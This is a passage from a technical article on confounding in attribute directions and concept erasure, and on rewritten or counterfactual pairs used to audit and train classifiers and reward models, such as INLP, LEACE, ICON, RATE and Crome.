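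Projection can also overcorrect, because d_b may be confounded as well. Let s and g be perpendicular directions of length 1 that change only smiling and only maleness, and suppose the two attributes have a correlation of 0.5. Uncorrected data then give s + 0.5g as the smile direction and g + 0.5s as the maleness direction. The cosine between these is 0.8, so projection subtracts 0.8 times the second from the first:

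(s + 0.5g) − 0.8(g + 0.5s) = 0.6s − 0.3g.

Before the correction, adding a smile raised maleness by half as much as it raised smiling, and now it lowers maleness in the same proportion. The new direction is exactly perpendicular to the confounded maleness direction, so checking the cosine between them would not reveal the error. Regression adjustment would have subtracted 0.5 times the confounded maleness direction, leaving 0.75s, which is pure smiling.

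### The necktie and the beard

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to make the directions for all of CelebA's 40 attributes perpendicular at once. In CelebA, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their uncorrected directions are similar. The method adjusts all the directions together to minimise

misfit + α × (sum of squared cosines between different directions).

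The misfit measures how badly each direction accounts for the activations of examples with and without its attribute, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The directions became almost perfectly perpendicular and, on average, still distinguished examples with and without each attribute nearly as well as before. The direction for "young" lost the most accuracy, and the one for "pale skin" improved. When α was very large, the directions stayed perpendicular but no longer matched their attributes.

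Erogullari and colleagues then used the necktie direction to edit faces in an image generator. The original direction added a moustache and glasses along with the tie. The corrected one added the tie and changed the rest of the face much less. As with White's smiles, the evidence is a few example pictures.

A second test used planted correlations and measured accuracy. The researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier would learn to use it. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction from the classifier's activations made it slightly less dependent on the timestamp but much less accurate on ordinary photographs. Removing the corrected direction gave good accuracy on both kinds of photograph. For this test, the researchers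 penalised selected pairs of attributes 100 times as heavily as the rest. The right pairs are easier to select when the experimenter has planted the correlation.

The penalty treats any angle other than a right angle as an error, even when two attributes are related by definition. For example, CelebA has separate labels for goatees and for having no beard, and a correct goatee direction should point away from the no-beard direction.

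### Concept erasure

*Concept erasure* changes the activations of every example so that a classifier can no longer detect an unwanted attribute, such as the gender of a text's author. One method, INLP (iterative null-space projection), trains a linear probe to detect the attribute, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until new probes fail.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that blocks all linear probes in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no attribute, it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes a single direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering by projection gives the same result if the activations already vary equally in every direction and have an average of zero.

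If the label z of each example is available, the formula becomes

x' = x − (Cov(x,z)/Var(z)) · (z − average z),

which is linear residualisation with the average restored. It therefore has the same cost. Erasing age from the brain-scan measurement would leave a covariance with disease of 0.32 instead of 0.50. A variant called SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses, preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. But the original covariance includes whatever the unwanted attribute contributed to it.

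Blocking linear probes also doesn't remove all information about the attribute. After erasure, the two groups have the same average activations, but one group's may still be more spread out, and a nonlinear classifier can detect that difference.

INLP has a further problem. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for the unwanted attribute can use features of the main task even when the attribute has features of its own that would give 100% accuracy. The small example below shows why. Each case has a number t, whose sign gives the task label, and a number c, whose sign gives the unwanted attribute.

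| Case | t and c before erasure | t and c after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Common | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Rare | −1, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Rare | 1, −3 | 2, −2 |

A probe that uses only c and a probe that uses t + c both classify every case correctly, but the nearest case is 1 unit from the first probe's boundary and 1.41 units from the second's. Training that maximises this margin therefore selects t + c. Projecting out that direction sets both t and c to zero in the common cases, so a classifier that used t alone can no longer classify them. In the rare cases, c keeps its original sign, so the unwanted attribute remains.

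Kumar and colleagues tested this on three real collections of text and one artificial one. They first trained classifiers that didn't use the unwanted attribute, so erasing it should not have affected them. One task was to recognise contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the unwanted attribute. Whenever contradictions and negation words were correlated, repeated INLP steps eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%, where chance was 50%.

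Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In the artificial data, where the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy first fell after several erasure steps. By then, changing the unwanted attribute in a text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure. Another method, which trains the representation to prevent a probe from detecting the attribute, also caused a classifier that hadn't used the unwanted attribute to start using it.

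A fall in accuracy after erasing an attribute is not reliable evidence that the model was using it, though researchers sometimes treat it that way. In these results, accuracy also fell in models that weren't using the attribute. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any erasure method on a clean classifier first. LEACE avoids this failure because it doesn't train a probe or repeat its projections, but it still removes task information that is correlated with the erased attribute.

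### Estimating many attributes together

Probes usually test one attribute at a time, so each gets credit for everything correlated with it. ICON, a method from August 2026, estimates many attributes jointly. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, use it to find out which attributes account for the variation in each layer of an image classifier:

1. Take a few hundred labelled examples and record the layer's activations.
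2. Find the combination of attributes, including the correct answer, that varies most closely with some combination of activations. Remove it and repeat.
3. Divide the variance explained by each combination among its attributes, starting with the one that has the largest weight.
4. Report the variance that none of the attributes explains.

Step 3 assigns any variance that two attributes share to the stronger one. This is a convention, since correlated data don't show which attribute is responsible. It reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a weaker attribute that the model uses.

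In simulations with 100 attributes, 85 of which had no influence on the pictures, ICON's errors in the two hidden layers tested were 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the final output, a form of ordinary regression did slightly better than ICON.

Rane and colleagues also audited a skin-cancer classifier trained without any photographs framed by a microscope lens. They added such frames to some of the melanoma test photographs and to no others. Even when the correlation between frames and melanomas reached 0.94, ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the frames. A linear probe attributed up to 12% to them.

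The most useful test used a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, while a probe also pointed to body mass and several other attributes. Retraining the model on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated lowered its accuracy to 53.3%, so most of its original advantage over guessing had come from sex.

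A second model predicted people's age from brain scans. The probe ranked employment status as the most important attribute after age, while ICON gave it almost no weight. Rane and colleagues couldn't check this on a sample in which employment didn't vary with age, because the youngest groups contained no retired people. A statistical test on the existing data found no significant dependence on employment.

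ICON measures what a model represents, and nobody has yet shown that steering along its directions causes fewer off-target changes.

### Attributes that nobody measured

In the brain-age model, 30 labelled attributes and age left about 22% of the variation in the predictions unexplained. In the hidden layers of the skin-cancer models, the unexplained share was about 80% or more. Some of the unexplained variation may come from known attributes that the model represents nonlinearly, and some from unlabelled attributes. ICON can't separate the two or identify the unlabelled attributes.

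Weighting, regression, projection and erasure can correct an attribute only if they have a label or a direction for it, which is why White couldn't balance the blurred photographs on brightness. Correcting only some of the attributes may also help much less than one would expect. In the earlier example, 64 independent attributes each had a correlation of 0.1 with the target. The table shows what happens when the target rises by δ and an analyst holds some of the 64 fixed.

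| Attributes held fixed | Shift in each of the others | Combined off-target change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10δ | 0.80δ |
| 32 | 0.15δ | 0.83δ |
| 48 | 0.19δ | 0.77δ |
| 60 | 0.25δ | 0.50δ |
| 64 | – | 0 |

Holding half of the attributes fixed slightly increases the total off-target change. The measured attributes can no longer account for any of the increase in the target, so more of it must come from the unmeasured ones. With k attributes held fixed, the variance left in the target is 1 − 0.01k, and each remaining attribute shifts by 0.1δ divided by that variance. Even with 60 of the 64 held fixed, the off-target change is half as long as the intended one. An analyst who doesn't know how many attributes are missing can't tell which row of the table applies.

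## Trials of rewritten pairs

Unlike a statistical correction, a true counterfactual pair would hold every other attribute fixed, even those that nobody had listed. Suppose a model represents an example as

x = a·d + g(z),

where a is 1 if the target attribute is present and 0 if not, d is the change it causes, and z is everything else. Subtracting one version from the other gives d + g(z) − g(z) = d, so z cancels whether or not anyone has measured it.

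If a rewrite also changes z to z', the difference is d + g(z') − g(z). Averaging over many pairs removes the effect of accidental changes, but not of a rewriter's habits. White's blur filter produced nearly true pairs because it was a fixed formula, and no such formula exists for politeness or formality. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) describes a language model that made a text less formal by adding slang and filler phrases. The filler lengthened the sentences, which raised a standard measure of reading difficulty from 9.9 to 12.6.

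Even imperfect pairs contain information that ordinary data lack. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, study panels of language models that score answers. Their scores can rise together because an answer is better or because it is better formatted. In the simplest case, the scores are

x = uq + vc,

where q is quality, c is formatting, and u and v give each judge's response to them. If q and c are independent and normally distributed, rotating u and v produces the same distribution of scores, as with smile width and brightness. But if somebody reformats an answer without changing its quality, the scores change by v times the change in formatting, which reveals v.

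Shin and Sala used pairs like these to make a panel's combined score less sensitive to formatting, wordiness and the order of answers. Their method beat the existing ways of combining judges' scores on 11 of 12 datasets. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, its average error was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the best existing method.

Unlike pairs that vary the target, these pairs vary the unwanted attribute, so someone has to identify it first. Flawed rewrites are a problem for both kinds. For example, if reformatting also makes an answer clearer, the method will suppress some sensitivity to quality. Adding pairs reduces sampling error but not the error from flawed rewrites.

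### Human edits of film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit 2,440 film reviews. The editors had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. One edit changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and another put sarcastic quotation marks around "realistic". Adding examples edited this way to the training data is called *counterfactual data augmentation*.

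The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers, one based on word counts and the other on BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | Word counts: original reviews | Word counts: edited reviews | BERT: original reviews | BERT: edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
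| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative opinion and "romantic" a positive one. The editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so each word appeared about equally often with both labels in the combined data. The words therefore stopped predicting the opinion, without anyone having to identify genre as a confounder.

The high scores on edited reviews are weaker evidence, because a classifier could learn the editors' habits. BERT could distinguish edited from original reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Text from other sources is a better test. Replacing half of 3,400 original training reviews with edited ones raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

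### Why edited data can make a model less robust

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for a second task, deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained a language model on 1,700 of the original examples and 6,600 edited versions of them. On sentences from other sources, this model did better than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 unedited examples.

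One reason may be that edits repeat most of the original text. The edited collection contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) identifies a more fundamental problem. Suppose a text describes two children eating pizza, and a second sentence says that two children are eating. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears in both versions, once with each label, so a classifier learns to ignore it. But changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction. The pairs remove the influence of "two" just as the film reviews removed the influence of "horror", even though the number of children, unlike a film's genre, matters to the answer.

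Joshi and He proved that, in a simple linear model, editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than not editing at all. They then trained classifiers on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edits of a single kind, and compared them with a classifier trained on 1,400 unedited pairs.

| Training data | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on changes in negation |
|---|---|---|---|
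| Unedited | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on new examples of that kind and reduced it on the other kinds. Mixing more kinds of edit improved accuracy on text from other sources, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

The editors also introduced correlations. An easy way to make one sentence contradict another is to add "not", and negation words predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the original. On examples that contained a negation word but no contradiction, training on edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for unedited data. Huang and colleagues had found a similar weakness when they tested their models on sentences ending in the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true". The model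 trained on edits did worse than even the one trained on only the 1,700 unedited examples.

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger and more varied changes. This improved opinion classification on text from new sources, in some settings more than human edits did. But larger changes leave less of the text fixed, so more of the other attributes can change along with the target.

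### RATE

Instead of trying to perfect the rewrites, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, try to cancel their flaws. RATE measures how much a reward model's score depends on one attribute of an answer:

1. Label each answer as having the attribute or not.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result, restoring the attribute's original value.
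4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over all the answers.

The score of the original answer is not used. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to reviews that did. One of them received these scores:

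| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

GPT-4o, the rewriter, corrected the original's typing errors without being asked. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points. Neither rewrite contains typing errors, so comparing the two gives the correct answer of 0.

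To see when this works, suppose the reward is A + B, where B depends only on the attributes that rewriting may disturb. The difference between the two rewrites is then

A(with) − A(without) + B(one rewrite) − B(other rewrite).

The last two terms cancel on average if rewriting changes these attributes in the same way whether it adds or removes the target. Treating A and B as additive is a second assumption, which would fail if, for example, typing errors had a larger effect in a positive review than in a negative one.

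Reber and colleagues compared RATE with two simpler methods. The *naive* method compares the average rewards of reviews with and without the attribute, and the other compares each original with a single rewrite. As they added errors to more of the words, the estimated penalty for starting with a vowel grew under both simpler methods, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

The RATE paper also measures how length affects a classifier that rates how positive a review is. The researchers increased the correlation between length and opinion until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly with the correlation, but RATE's stayed near zero throughout. At the highest correlation, the data contained no short positive or long negative reviews, so GPT-4o supplied them.

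For several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of the naive method.

RATE can't cancel a change that reverses along with the target. Lengthening an answer usually adds detail and shortening it removes detail, so RATE would count the value of the detail as an effect of length. Rewriters may also be better at adding an attribute than removing it, or the reverse. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a GPT-5-mini judge rated the quality of direct rewrites 9.4 out of 10 on average when they added an attribute and 8.0 when they removed one. Some of that gap may come from failing to remove the target completely, but it is still a reason to check, for each attribute, the assumption that rewriting errors cancel.

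### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses rewritten pairs to train a reward model rather than to measure one. Its method, Crome, first prompts a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy or clarity. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

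These rewrites can change unwanted attributes as well. Suppose the clearer of two explanations of photosynthesis is also longer. A reward model could learn to prefer it for its length. Crome therefore also presents the same two explanations as answers to an unrelated question, for example about Roman law, and labels them a tie. Neither answers that question, so the longer one should not get a higher reward. For a tie, training minimises

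−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two rewards and σ converts it into a probability of preference. This loss is smallest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.69. At Δ = 2 it is 1.13.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

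| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Across three base models and two kinds of reward model, Crome had the best average in all six comparisons, though RRM did better on hard chat questions in three of them. In another test, each reward model chose the best of 32 answers. A GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the standard model's 22%, with ties in the rest.

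Training with ties worked better than training on the improved and worsened answers alone, which supports the concern about unwanted changes. But the ties don't guarantee that the reward model ignores length. It could learn to ignore length only when both answers miss the question, and still favor longer answers otherwise. Crome's theoretical analysis doesn't settle this, because it assumes that changing a wanted attribute never changes an unwanted one.

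Some of the improvement may also come from knowledge encoded in the rewriting model. The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify the attributes and write the pairs. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B in its place, Crome's average lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

### Prompt pairs that tie age to gender

Generated pairs can introduce a confound that the original data lacked. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) computes attribute directions for image generators from pairs of prompts written by a language model. When the pairs contrasted "a young woman" with "an old man", the resulting age direction also changed the person's gender.

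To reduce the confounding, they instruct the language model to write balanced pairs, such as "a young person" and "an old person", with the rest of the sentence unchanged. They then average only the internal vectors for the words that differ, "young" and "old". In their example pictures, the new direction changed age with much less effect on gender. But the generator's text encoder may itself associate "old" with glasses or grey hair, and balanced prompts wouldn't remove that association.

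Pairs for language models can have the same flaw. One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's pairs for formality contrasts drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about the quarter. The two prompts differ in formality, but also in medium, audience and probably length. A vector computed from such pairs would include all of these differences.

### Attributes that no rewrite can change alone

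A rewriter can remove typing errors without changing the argument, but can't change the skill behind it that way, because skill affects which evidence an author chooses, which objections they anticipate and how clearly they write. A more skilled version with all of these unchanged would be the same text. The person requesting the rewrite therefore has to decide which changes count as part of skill, as someone adding a smile to a picture of a face has to decide whether the mouth may open.

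Reber and colleagues ran into a milder form of this problem with helpfulness. Asking for a "more helpful" answer is vague, and asking for added relevant information instead is more precise but changes what is being measured. Some attributes also don't apply to certain texts. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o wrote about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

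The rewriter's ability also limits these trials. It can worsen an expert's argument by inserting a mistake, but a less skilled author might have chosen a different argument from the start. Improving an argument is harder still, because a rewriter can't reliably add an insight it doesn't have. It may instead add length, technical terms and a confident tone, which would recreate the correlation the pairs were meant to remove.

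Researchers could instead intervene on the author, by training some randomly chosen writers and comparing their later work with that of the others. The difference would reflect everything the training changed, including any changes in style, so it would not isolate the effect of skill. The results would also apply only to the levels of skill the writers reached.

### Pairs beyond the observed range

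Even perfect pairs show only the effects of the changes they contain. If the target's effect on another attribute followed a curve like the earlier cubic one, pairs made at low values of the target would barely show the curve. They would remove the confounding within the observed range, but predicting what happens beyond that range would still require an assumption.

Ekin and Gandelsman test how far they can push a direction. They start from the strongest example of the attribute among their prompts and keep doubling the steering strength while the picture remains within a set distance of the original. They find that some directions work beyond the range of the prompts. However, the distance measures the total change in the picture, so it can't distinguish an increase in the target attribute from an increase in off-target changes.

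Rewriting can fill gaps in a dataset if the rewriter has learned about the missing cases elsewhere. GPT-4o could write short positive reviews because such reviews are common outside the data that Reber and colleagues gave it. If the rewriter or generator can't produce the missing attribute value, there may be no usable pair. When Ekin and Gandelsman asked for pictures of a hand with five fingers and a hand with six, the generator drew five fingers both times.
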